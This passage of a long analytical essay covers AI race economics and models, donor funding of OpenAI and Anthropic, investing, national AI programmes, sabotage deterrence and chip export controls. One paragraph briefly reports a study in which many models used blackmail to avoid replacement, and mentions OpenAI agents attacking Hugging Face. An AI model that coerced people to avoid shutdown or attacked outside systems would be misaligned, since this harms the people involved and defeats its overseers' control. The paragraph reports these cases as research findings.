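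In Jensen and colleagues' model, whether more expensive compute helps depends on the technology, through θ. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, it also depends on the market. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that governments could limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. A philanthropist can't limit entry, so support alone might do harm by attracting more competitors. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a cautious public project can sometimes help, partly by leading private firms to be more careful.

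### When speed is valuable in itself

The 2023 model assumes that the prize is worth the same however good the winner's system is and whenever it arrives. Jensen and colleagues admit that their most hopeful result, about very large subsidies, depends on this assumption. If developers want advanced AI sooner for its own sake, a subsidised leader will keep working on performance even after its rivals have given up.

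Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, adds a value on speed. His model covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its compute to use for making AI more capable. Arriving earlier brings its profits forward and improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe caused by any developer ruins them all. A developer accepts another month of delay only if this reduces its measure of total danger by at least

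**N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π.**

Here N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate (a measure of impatience), κ is how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With three developers, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the result is about 8.3%. If one rule set everyone's pace, the industry would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.25%, because nobody would lose the prize by waiting. In Gan's example, racing developers finish in 18 months with a 75% risk of catastrophe. A common rule would extend this to 69 months and lower the risk to 6%.

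Impatience is a small part of the 8.3%, which suggests that a leader without serious rivals would slow down a lot. However, Gan leaves out the revenue developers earn from customers along the way, and a leader who wanted that revenue might not wait. The risk figures are also illustrative. He took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and chose κ so that racing developers would put half their compute into capability research. When he starts from a risk of 25% instead, a common rule lowers it to 4%, a reduction of 21 percentage points rather than 69.

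New entrants also raise the risk, from 53% with two developers to 81% with four. These figures assume that the danger from each developer shrinks as their number grows. If each new developer instead adds its own full share of danger, each may slow down, but the total risk still rises in every case calculated.

Gan finds that developers offset part of any safety improvement by going faster. If safety research became 25% more productive and nobody changed speed, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. But developers raise the share of compute they use for capability research from 50% to 61%, and the risk ends up at 66%. A funder who paid for this improvement would lose about a quarter of its benefit, but the race would still be safer. For the same reason, he expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, to leave the speed of the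 race unchanged. The accord requires safety controls and audits but does not limit speed.

Paying one developer to slow down achieves much less than a common rule. If one of Gan's three developers almost stops capability research, the other two reduce their share from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the common rule achieves. A smaller slowdown could even lead the rivals to speed up. With three developers, the rivals slow down in response only if the prize is more than three times as valuable as what each company keeps without winning it. UChicago Harris describes the result of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues more optimistically, saying that if one company can credibly commit to more safety and less speed, its competitors should slow down too.

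### When developers can watch each other

In all of these models, developers choose once and never react to what happens later. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead lets two firms decide at each moment whether to stop for good. If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, they push the technology only up to a limit. Near that limit, each firm knows that its rival will prefer to stop too as soon as it sees the first firm stop. If firms learn too slowly that their rival has stopped, both may continue until disaster strikes.

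Armstrong and colleagues found instead that information makes a race more dangerous, but their teams learn about capabilities before making a single choice of safety level. The firms here learn whether a rival has stopped and can still respond. Even so, faster detection does not always help. If a firm is only moderately sure that its rival is rational, faster detection can tempt it to wait for the rival to stop first.

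In the second model, from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can slow down and speed up again. Danger arises when the leading system gets ahead of a safety threshold, which rises steadily as safety research advances. Firms race if the danger is low, but advance no faster than the threshold if it is high. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible, so a funder might only need to change what each firm expects the other to do. A safe pace is harder to maintain if firms can hide new systems until release, because one can build a large lead before the other reacts.

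Faster safety research makes the firms more likely to hold back. Suppose their profits would grow by 20% a year if both raced at full speed, and the danger is constant once they pass the threshold. If safety advances at half of full speed, they would prefer both keeping pace with it to both racing when the yearly hazard is at least 10%. If safety advances at 80% of full speed, a hazard of 4% is enough. But even very fast safety research does not rule out a race, because each firm may still expect the other to run ahead.

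Fudenberg and Koh take the speed of safety research as given, and so does *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models a two-sided race such as the one between the United States and China. Neither model can therefore show how a subsidy would lead a developer to move compute between safety and performance, which the 2023 model was built to study.

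## Does funding a safety-minded developer reduce risk or add a competitor?

Donors who worried about AI funded DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic while each was small. In most of the race models, an extra competitor raises the risk even if it is careful. The donors thought someone else would have funded these companies anyway, so their own money would add little to the race, and they hoped to gain some influence over safety in return. Both expectations can now be checked, partly because Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made hundreds of pages of private messages public.

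### From DeepMind to OpenAI

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Peter Thiel, Musk and Jaan Tallinn were among its first investors. Musk later said he had invested to keep an eye on the technology, not to make money. Google bought the company in January 2014. The founders got Google to promise an ethics board, but the early shareholders no longer had any say, and Google now owned the lead their money had helped build.

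Fear of Google's lead soon produced a competitor. In an email of 25 May 2015, included in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Sam Altman told Musk he thought humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI, and that it would therefore be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". A month later Altman proposed a laboratory with safety as "a first-class requirement" and a governing group of five, including himself, Musk, Bill Gates and Dustin Moskovitz. Musk gave a more personal reason when he testified in 2026, saying that Google's co-founder Larry Page had called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than about AI. 93.5 The Lloyd reported that Musk said he had asked what the opposite of Google would be, and that his answer was "an open-source nonprofit".

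OpenAI was competing with DeepMind before it opened. On 11 December 2015, the day of the public announcement, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to his recruits and asked Musk whether he could raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Ten weeks later Musk called for "a high sense of urgency", and soon after he said that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress".

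Musk wanted OpenAI to announce a $1 billion commitment because he thought $100 million would look hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending, and he promised to cover whatever other donors did not. The nonprofit eventually raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from other donors, according to OpenAI figures in Fortune (2024).

Even the full billion would not have lasted. OpenAI (2024) says it realised in early 2017 that building AGI would take billions of dollars of compute. That July its co-founder Ilya Sutskever asked for 5,000 graphics chips instead of 600, and guessed that AGI would need a total of less than $10 billion of hardware. The founders agreed to create a for-profit company but not on who would control it. In OpenAI's account, Musk demanded a majority of the shares and complete control, the others refused, and he left in February 2018. OpenAI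 published this account while Musk was suing it, and chose which emails to include. It set up a for-profit arm in 2019, and Microsoft invested $1 billion the same year. Altman testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

By October 2022, OpenAI was itself worried about new competitors. Willison (2026) reproduces an email in which Altman told the board that he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He wanted to do it soon, before the start-up Stability AI or someone else did, and thought it would make "new efforts" harder to fund. OpenAI released no such model at the time, but the email is direct evidence that the prospect of a new competitor can hurry a developer's plans.

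Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that after the jury found Musk had sued too late, the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact, not law. The appeal that International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) described in the summer of 2026 was in a separate trade secrets case brought by Musk's company xAI. Gold and Delouya reported that Musk told the court, "I gave them free funding to create a startup." His $38 million had bought no shares, and his influence ended when he left.

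### Open Philanthropy's $30 million

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) explained why it recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, spread evenly over three years. OpenAI had first asked about money for safety research, but Open Philanthropy proposed general support, which OpenAI could spend as it liked, and a board seat for Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director. Karnofsky and one other board member would oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work. He planned to visit about once a week and argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and good basic research.

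The case for the grant rested mainly on this partnership. Open Philanthropy wanted to be close to a company that was trying to build transformative AI, was advancing the field and employed top researchers. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fit that description best. Working with one of them could make safety research more respectable, help safety researchers' careers and teach Open Philanthropy about the field.

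Open Philanthropy expected the amount to surprise readers. It argued that if transformative AI came within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than organisations that worked only on reducing risk. It also found planning more than ten years ahead very hard, and thought a close relationship with a leading developer would be useful in more situations than any single line of research.

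Open Philanthropy had some reservations about funding OpenAI. OpenAI had launched with a promise to distribute AI broadly, which Open Philanthropy thought could be the wrong approach if institutions had to keep major breakthroughs secret to prevent accidents or misuse. By 2017 it no longer knew of any clear disagreement with OpenAI, but it expected that some might appear. It also disliked providing too much of any organisation's budget, but it found its share of OpenAI's acceptable because OpenAI had enough other donors. It planned informal reviews each year and a fuller one after three years to assess whether OpenAI was a significant positive force for reducing AI risk, or was at least becoming one with Open Philanthropy's help.

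The announcement also disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

Open Philanthropy's published case for the grant does not discuss whether it could speed up AI development or intensify a race. This is a serious gap, since Christiano had discussed the effects of faster progress with the organisation two years earlier.

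### Hoffman's objection

Ben Hoffman argued in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* that if OpenAI's research led towards superintelligence, its existence made an arms race with DeepMind more likely. In his view, DeepMind had been far enough ahead to stop and check its work, and was less free to do so with a close competitor. He also argued that OpenAI helped less careful groups catch up by publishing its results.

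Hoffman thought it more likely that the research did not lead towards superintelligence. In that case, OpenAI was drawing money, attention and recruits away from people working directly on alignment. The grant was larger than Open Philanthropy's recent grants to four AI safety organisations combined, and it also took up much of Karnofsky's time for AI safety.

Commenters replied that there had never been a two-company race. Google Brain, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu all had large research groups older than OpenAI. One argued that DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had done far more than OpenAI to spur competition, especially in Asia. Hoffman admitted that he might have overrated DeepMind, but noted that Open Philanthropy seemed to share his view of which organisations mattered. Another commenter expected people to take safety more seriously when an organisation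 with impressive research of its own raised it.

Later events support Hoffman's first case more than the one he thought likelier. The other groups existed, but most did not spend heavily on large language models until OpenAI had shown that the models would sell. The journalist Karen Hao, who wrote a history of OpenAI, concluded that even Google and DeepMind held back from unlimited spending on scale until after ChatGPT. Hoffman's picture of a patient DeepMind is doubtful, though, because DeepMind belonged to a public company with a strong incentive to use a profitable discovery.

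### Did the money matter?

Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for the grant, later reread messages from 2016 and discussed them with Karnofsky. He put the chance that OpenAI would not have started without Open Philanthropy at "effectively 0%". That is hard to dispute, since OpenAI was already more than a year old when it received the grant. He thought that with less money, OpenAI would most likely have raised funds and created its for-profit arm before 2019, or its first donors would have given more. If he is right about the for-profit arm, the grant may have delayed OpenAI's move into commercial work.

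A critic answered that the important question was whether OpenAI would have succeeded, and that money and luck are partly interchangeable in research. He compared experiments to drawing balls from an urn. Each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a result impressive enough to attract a large investor. With x million dollars, the chance of at least one success is

**1 − 0.99ˣ.**

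OpenAI's nonprofit raised about $135 million, presumably including Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant. On these invented odds, it had a 74% chance of success with the grant and a 65% chance without it. But if OpenAI could have drawn on $1 billion, the grant made almost no difference, because OpenAI was almost certain to succeed either way.

Moskovitz thought the analogy was bad because a laboratory can survive without a major success. After a modest one, it can raise less money at a lower price, as he had watched the AI company Vicarious do repeatedly while he sat on its board. He also pointed out that OpenAI's first funders had in theory pledged up to $1 billion.

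The lawsuit's documents weaken that last point. Musk was the pledge's main guarantor, and he left after giving less than $45 million. The grant was also sizable for OpenAI. The 5,000 chips Sutskever requested would have cost about $17 to 18 million over a year, so $10 million could have covered more than half of that. Moskovitz's point about smaller rounds still holds, because OpenAI's staff were already well known and Microsoft had been selling it compute at a discount. The grant probably gave OpenAI a little more time and a few more experiments but did not determine whether it survived.

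The grant may have sped up AI more through its influence on people than through the money itself. One defender of the grant guessed that safety-minded people who worked at OpenAI had brought AI forward by six months to three years, and that the money had done almost nothing by comparison. He did not think the grant was responsible for most of those people's choices. But if its implicit endorsement caused even 1% of that speed-up, it brought AI forward by between 2 and 11 days. By the delay formula, $10 billion of extra compute in 2026 would bring it forward by about six days if compute grows 2.2-fold a year. His estimate is only a guess, and higher than most people's, but it shows why a funder's endorsement can matter more than its money.

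The same defender said the grant was probably Open Philanthropy's best, because it bought influence cheaply. He would gladly speed up the race by 0.001% to make OpenAI care 5% more about alignment. A critic, who was very unsure, replied that even a 0.1% speed-up would outweigh that gain.

It is hard to show how much influence the board seat brought, as Moskovitz acknowledged, though he said that Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, and Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, joined it that year. She was one of the four directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023, and she lost her seat when he returned. A safety-minded majority on the board could not overrule the staff and investors of a company that by then was worth tens of billions of dollars. Also in 2023, OpenAI promised a new alignment team a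 fifth of the compute it had secured so far. The team's co-leader, Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, writing that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute, and OpenAI dissolved it.

### Who paid for Anthropic

Amodei helped lead the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI. He, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left to found Anthropic in 2021. On 28 May that year, Anthropic (2021) announced a first funding round of $124 million. Tallinn led the round, and the other investors included Moskovitz, James McClave, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research.

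The cryptocurrency exchange FTX joined only in the second round, though many accounts add it to this list. Its head, Sam Bankman-Fried, then a prominent donor to AI safety, led that $580 million round in 2022. Anthropic also named his colleagues Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh among the investors, along with Tallinn, McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. FTX invested about $500 million in exchange for non-voting shares.

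The correction matters because venture funds could more easily have supplied the first round than the second. Cohere, another language-model start-up, raised $40 million from venture investors in September 2021 and $125 million the following February. Anthropic's founders, who had worked on GPT-3, could surely have found $124 million. The second round came to more than $14 million for each of Anthropic's roughly 40 employees, when the company had no product on sale and ChatGPT did not exist. It is less clear that ordinary investors would have paid that much. If money from safety-minded funders sped Anthropic up, it probably did so through the second round, in 2022.

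FTX went bankrupt that November. Its administrators sold the Anthropic shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, and the largest buyer was a company owned by an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund. Investors who choose a company for its values can't control who later owns their shares.

### Tallinn's case for investing and Dai's for staying out

Tallinn says his policy is to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He gives three reasons. First, well-known AI founders raise money easily, so if he had declined to invest in Anthropic, venture funds would probably have backed it from the start. Second, he gives more as his wealth grows. Third, his shares gain value when AI advances quickly, which is also when his giving is more needed.

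The first reason depends on how many people act together. Anthropic did not need Tallinn's money in particular, but one critic suggested that it would have had a harder start if the whole safety community had refused to support it, including the engineers who went to work there. The critic conceded that the community would then also have lost its influence with the founders. Tallinn acknowledged that naming sympathetic investors may have helped with early recruiting, though he was not sure. He believed the founders had wanted to keep the profit motive of venture funds out of their initial strategy, so on his account the money gave Anthropic some freedom from commercial pressure. Little of that freedom can remain now that Anthropic is a listed company with enormous spending commitments.

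His other two reasons hold only if he can sell his shares in time. Tallinn concedes that shares in private companies are hard to turn into grants, and that his policy does poorly if dangerous AI arrives very soon. He gives about half of his money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose recorded grants rose from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024. Those are large sums for AI safety, but Anthropic alone owes more than $41 million every six hours for computing and other commitments.

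Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has written about AI risk since the 1990s, declined a chance to invest in Anthropic. He did not want to signal approval of its plans and safety views, or take part in something he thought increased the risk of catastrophe. He also feared that owning shares would bias what he thought and said about the company.

Someone later asked Dai whether he regretted giving up a gain of about 350 times his money. He said he did not, partly because he had trouble finding anyone he could trust to spend it without doing harm. He had often regretted his past attempts to direct resources to others. A larger fortune has little value to a donor with these doubts. Tallinn is more confident that good grants exist, which explains much of their disagreement.

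They also disagree about whether people should choose as though deciding for everyone who reasons as they do. Tallinn grants that the case against investing is fair if they should, because a refusal by all of them would have had more effect than his alone. Dai doesn't rely on that argument. He suspects that people differ too much in their values and tolerance for risk for one person's decision to be good evidence of another's.

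### Anthropic's case for being at the frontier

Anthropic argued in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that some dangers appear only in the most capable systems, so safety researchers need to work with those systems. A leading developer can also set an example for its competitors and speak to governments with more authority. At first Anthropic tried to build such systems without speeding up other developers. It trained the first version of its Claude model in spring 2022 and kept it for research, and it began a wider release only after ChatGPT had narrowed the gap between Claude and publicly available models.

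Some evidence suggests that a leading developer can influence rules. In September 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a California bill that requires large developers to publish their safety plans. Much of the industry opposed the bill, but it became law that month. Support from a company that would have to obey the law made it harder to claim that the rules were unworkable. When Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace a year later, the heads of rival companies backed him publicly. A nonprofit director would not have received that response, though the rivals' backing has so far produced little restraint.

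The argument about research access looks weaker than it did in 2021. In June 2025 Anthropic published a study of 16 models from several developers, and many of the models resorted to blackmail in a simulated office when they faced replacement. Anyone who could pay for ordinary access could have tested most of those models. In 2026 OpenAI let researchers from Redwood and METR work at its offices to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Some experiments do require access to a model's internal workings or training process, which developers seldom share. But a funder might secure that access by contract or by law for much less than it costs to fund a frontier developer.

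Commercial pressure has also changed what Anthropic is willing to do. In July 2025 Amodei told staff in a leaked memo that the company would seek investment from Gulf states, although this would probably enrich "dictators". He wrote that it was hard to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success. According to thezvi's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic now plans to slow down only with the rest of the industry, apart from its six-week delay in November 2026.

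The effect on competitors is harder to measure. One forum critic argues that few companies are at the frontier, so each one puts pressure on the others to release products with less testing. Even a developer unconcerned about catastrophe has reasons to delay a release, such as fixing bugs, but another strong competitor makes it harder to wait. The same critic doubts that Anthropic still shortens timelines by much, but thinks its founding probably did. Events in 2025 are consistent with competitive pressure. Anthropic released its programming agent, Claude Code, in February, and OpenAI and Google had both released similar tools by the end of June, though they may already have been working on them.

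The delay formula gives a rough estimate of Anthropic's direct effect through compute. The $69.8 billion that Anthropic must pay within a year is about a tenth of the four large technology companies' planned capital spending. If half of that demand would not exist without Anthropic, then Anthropic brings an AI milestone forward by about three weeks, assuming 2.2-fold annual growth and enough chips to meet the demand. If rivals would have bought all but a tenth of the same compute, the milestone comes only about four days sooner. Both effects are small, so the case for or against Anthropic depends mostly on how it changes its competitors' behaviour.

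A new donor is in a different position from Tallinn in 2021. According to Jensen and colleagues' model, a grant or investment too small to put the favoured developer far ahead may make the race more dangerous. Such funding would also buy no influence, because the founders control the votes.

### Ordinary shares

Most people who ask whether they should invest in AI buy shares on a stock exchange rather than lead a funding round. Their money goes to the shares' previous owner. The company gains only if the purchase raises the share price, which lets it raise more money from each new share it sells and give employees fewer shares for the same pay. A higher share price lowers the company's cost of capital (the return that investors require), which makes more projects worth funding.

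Buying a small number of shares in a company as large as Anthropic has almost no effect. Suppose a donor buys $10 million of its shares, and every dollar spent permanently adds a dollar to the company's market value of about $2 trillion. The share price would rise by 0.0005%. If Anthropic later sold $26 billion of new shares, it would receive an extra $130,000. In practice, other investors would probably sell in response and reverse most of the rise.

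| Purchase | Who receives the money | Likely help to the company |
|---|---|---|
| First round of a new developer | The company | Large if other investors are doubtful, small if they are competing to join |
| Late private round that is hard to fill | The company | Noticeable, especially if it reassures others |
| Popular stock-market listing | Mostly the company | Very small, since someone else would have bought |
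| Shares on an exchange | The previous owner | Almost none, unless many investors follow |

Some funding rounds are hard to fill, such as OpenAI's attempt to raise $20 billion in late 2026. An investor who supplied $1 billion would cover 5% of that target and might persuade others that the price was reasonable. Refusing to join such a round has more effect than selling the same value of Nvidia shares.

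Selling shares is just as weak a tool as buying them. In *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2021), Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen estimated that ethical investors raise the cost of capital of the companies they avoid by too little to change what those companies do. To raise it by more than one percentage point, such investors would have to own over 80% of all investable wealth. The boycott of apartheid South Africa, which supporters of divestment often cite, began small and spread, but Siew Hong Teoh, Ivo Welch and Paul Wazzan found in 1999 that it had little visible effect on the share prices of companies doing business there. Its political effect may have been greater.

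The better reasons to sell shares in AI companies concern the owner. Someone with a large holding has a motive to hope for a boom and play down the danger, and critics can point to that motive whenever the owner speaks about regulation. Dai wanted to avoid this problem from the beginning. A foundation could limit it by letting independent managers hold its shares or, as one critic suggested to Tallinn, by publishing its concerns about a company before investing.

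Safety donors as a group also own too much of one company, Anthropic. If it does well, its founders, staff and Tallinn will all have more to give at the same time, and the best projects will already have money, so an extra dollar is worth more to the field if Anthropic does badly. A donor who wants to profit from fast AI progress can get much the same hedge from a wider range of technology shares, and then has less reason to care which developer wins.

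## Do national programmes and export controls make rivals speed up?

A donor who buys AI shares is unlikely to alarm a foreign government, but a national AI programme may well do so, because other states have to guess what it is for. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. A state invests to make itself safer, a rival sees the investment as a threat and responds in kind, and both may end up less safe even though neither wanted a conflict.

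In *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Robert Jervis argued that the dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and when outsiders can't tell whether a state is preparing to attack or to defend itself. AI meets the second condition. A data centre used to design medicines can contain the same chips as one used to plan cyberattacks, and a satellite photograph of the building doesn't show what the chips are used for.

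A false belief about a rival can be enough to keep a race going. Founders Pledge's *How philanthropists can help slow the race to dangerous AI* gives two Cold War examples. In the 1950s American experts feared a "missile gap" and rushed to build long-range missiles, although the Soviet Union had four and the United States had about forty. Later the Soviet Union kept up an enormous biological weapons programme because its leaders thought President Nixon's renunciation of such weapons was a trick, though it was real. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, chose these cases to make its point, so they don't show how often states react this way.

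### Japan's Fifth Generation project

The best completed case in computing is Japan's Fifth Generation project, which the country's trade ministry presented at a conference in Tokyo in October 1981. The ministry planned computers that would run many processors at once and draw logical conclusions from stored knowledge. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, put the total cost at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers. Three large Western programmes followed within three years of the conference.

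| Programme | Years | Budget | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation (Japan) | 1982–1992 | $417 million | Working parallel computers and new programming languages, but no commercial success |
| Strategic Computing (US) | 1983–1993 | $1 billion | No machine intelligence, but progress in parallel computing, driverless vehicles and logistics software |
| Alvey (UK) | From 1983, planned for five years | £350 million, about $630 million | Closer work between companies, universities and government |
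| ESPRIT, first phase (European Community) | 1984–1988 | About 1.5 billion ecus, the forerunner of the euro | Research partnerships across borders |

The evidence that Japan caused the response is strongest for Britain. In July 1982 a minister told Parliament that Britain supported the relevant technology only "in a rather fragmentary way", and that he had asked a committee under John Alvey of British Telecom to advise on further support (Hansard, 1982). Alvey wrote in *UK response to the 'fifth generation'* (1983) that the government formed the committee in response to the Japanese programme. The government put up £200 million and industry £150 million, according to Elektor's *Computers of tomorrow* (1986).

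Britain also had older reasons to act. The Scientist's *Alvey Provides Model for Collaboration* says Britain had failed to match American and Japanese efforts because government departments fought each other and university and industrial researchers were hostile to one another. Alvey's report broke the deadlock. Japan's announcement therefore probably affected when Britain acted, and perhaps how much it spent, more than whether it wanted to catch up.

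In *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, Treleaven says government delegations left the Tokyo conference believing Japan had a fundamentally better way to organise industrial research and might come to lead the world in computers. He says the European Commission created ESPRIT in response. But the Commission's Étienne Davignon had already been bringing together the heads of Europe's largest electronics companies, so Europe might well have had a similar programme anyway.

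The evidence is most mixed for the United States. In *Strategic Computing*, his history of the US programme, Roland (2002) lists Japan as one of several causes, along with better chips, the Reagan administration's military build-up and the ambitions of a few officials at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. DARPA's own plan, also titled *Strategic Computing* (1983), opens with problems in defence and recent technical advances.

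Japan mattered more when DARPA was seeking funding. Mediagust's *What is DARPA’s Strategic Computing Program?* (2019) quotes Roland's judgement that Congress was more worried about the Japanese project than the administration or computer researchers were. Edward Feigenbaum, a leading AI researcher, testified to a House committee in June 1983. He had just co-written a book warning that the United States could become "the first great postindustrial agrarian society". His field stood to receive much of the new funding, so he had an interest in making the Japanese threat sound serious.

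The American and British programmes together cost almost four times as much as the Japanese one. Even if Japan's announcement caused only a quarter of that spending, it led its rivals to spend about as much extra as Japan spent on its own programme.

It is much less clear that their spending sped up AI. DARPA promised that Strategic Computing would produce machines that could see, hear, speak and think like people. According to Roland, the agency abandoned that goal, kept the parts that worked and renamed the effort "high performance computing". Much of the AI money had gone into expert systems, programs that apply rules written by human specialists, and the market for them collapsed in the late 1980s. Supporters claim that one logistics program, first used around the 1991 Gulf War, repaid DARPA's entire spending on AI over three decades. The program benefited the army but did little to advance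 machine intelligence.

A similar response today would probably speed up AI more. In the 1980s, governments funded methods that nobody had shown would work at scale. Developers now know that more compute usually produces better models, so a government that matches its rival's spending can expect better models in return.

### Stargate and a "Manhattan Project" for AI

On 21 January 2025 President Trump stood beside Sam Altman of OpenAI, Masayoshi Son of the investment company SoftBank and Larry Ellison of Oracle as they announced Stargate. The new company intended to spend $500 billion over four years on American data centres for OpenAI, starting with $100 billion. The money was private, though the president's presence made it look like a national programme. The press had already reported in March 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft were planning a $100 billion data centre of the same name. By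 September 2025 the partners had announced sites that would cost more than $400 billion over three years.

Other governments soon announced large sums of their own. Within days of the Stargate announcement, the state-owned Bank of China promised at least 1 trillion yuan (about $137 billion) over five years for companies in the AI industry. In February 2025 President Macron presented €109 billion of planned investment in French AI and called it the French equivalent of Stargate.

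Stargate probably caused little of this. Most of France's total came from foreign investors with commercial reasons to build there, and a Chinese state bank needs more than a few days to design a five-year plan. China had also set up a separate 60 billion yuan AI fund just before Stargate became public. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January, which gave investors another reason to spend. But Macron's comparison suggests that Stargate made other leaders want to announce large investment figures.

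A government-run project could provoke a stronger reaction. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, with the aim of reaching AGI before China. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the commission had offered hardly any evidence that China's government was racing towards AGI. If he was right, the programme could prompt China to start racing.

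Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made a different objection in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They accept that superintelligence could give one state overwhelming military power, but argue that a rival that expected this would try to prevent it. The rival could spy on the state's project, corrupt its software, attack its power supply or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. The project would be hard to hide because it would need huge buildings, a great deal of electricity and thousands of staff.

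"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a stand-off in which each state holds back from a bid for AI dominance because it expects the other to sabotage the attempt. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It advises Washington to compete in chips and ordinary AI, keep dangerous systems away from terrorists, and prepare to deter a Chinese bid for dominance rather than make its own.

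Critics mainly doubt that sabotage would work well enough to deter anyone. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney pointed out that nuclear missiles are easy to recognise, while nobody knows which training run would lead to superintelligence. A breakthrough could come from better algorithms, which satellites can't see, and a developer can copy a model to another site before an attack. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation worried that a strike on American or Chinese soil could start a war between nuclear powers. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied that Cold War deterrence also worked without perfect information or precise red lines.

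Deterrence by sabotage has its own security dilemma. A state that moves its data centres underground to protect them looks as if it is preparing the bid its rival has threatened to stop.

Merging American developers into a single project would also end the race between them, an advantage that *Superintelligence Strategy* gives little weight. In most of the race models, fewer competitors means less risk. Whether that outweighs a stronger Chinese reaction depends on how close China is. If Chinese developers are a few months behind, the merged project would still be racing them.

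### How far export controls limited Chinese compute

US controls on chip exports are the largest real attempt to slow one competitor. On 7 October 2022, the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the machines for making advanced chips. Nvidia responded by selling China versions with slower connections between chips. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, the basis of R1, on 2,048 of these chips. In October 2023 the department closed this loophole by measuring computing power relative to chip size instead of connection speed (Mondaq, *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, 2023). It also extended the licence requirements to 43 countries that month.

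Chinese developers then rented the chips they could not buy. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of advanced American AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), and Chinese companies used the chips there over the internet. Other developers probably smuggled chips. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models suggesting that their developers had used Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips.

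Some restricted chips still reached China, but the controls held Chinese developers back. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024, before he had an American audience to persuade, that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had delayed its next model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips. A US official, Jeffrey Kessler, estimated that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, while analysts thought Nvidia had sold China about a million of its weakened H20 chips in 2024. In a 2025 survey of large AI computing clusters, Epoch AI found about 75% of the total performance in the United States and 15% in China. The survey covered only a fraction of the world's clusters, and Chinese owners have reasons to hide theirs.

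### Did the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* notes that Chinese companies intensified their work on domestic AI chips after the 2022 bans. But China had already been trying to build its own chip industry for years.

| Change in China | What had happened before October 2022 | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| State investment in chips | National funds of about 139 billion yuan in 2014 and 204 billion in 2019 | A third fund of 344 billion yuan in 2024 |
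| Home-made AI chips | Huawei launched its Ascend 910 in 2019 | The chipmaker Cambricon's revenue rose more than fortyfold in a year, to 2.9 billion yuan in the first half of 2025 |
| Advanced manufacturing | The chipmaker SMIC was producing 7-nanometre chips by mid-2022 | Spending on chipmaking equipment rose about 75% between 2022 and 2024 |
| Self-sufficiency | A 2015 plan set a target of 70% for core components and materials by 2025 | Beijing discouraged companies from buying Nvidia chips even when Washington allowed the sales |

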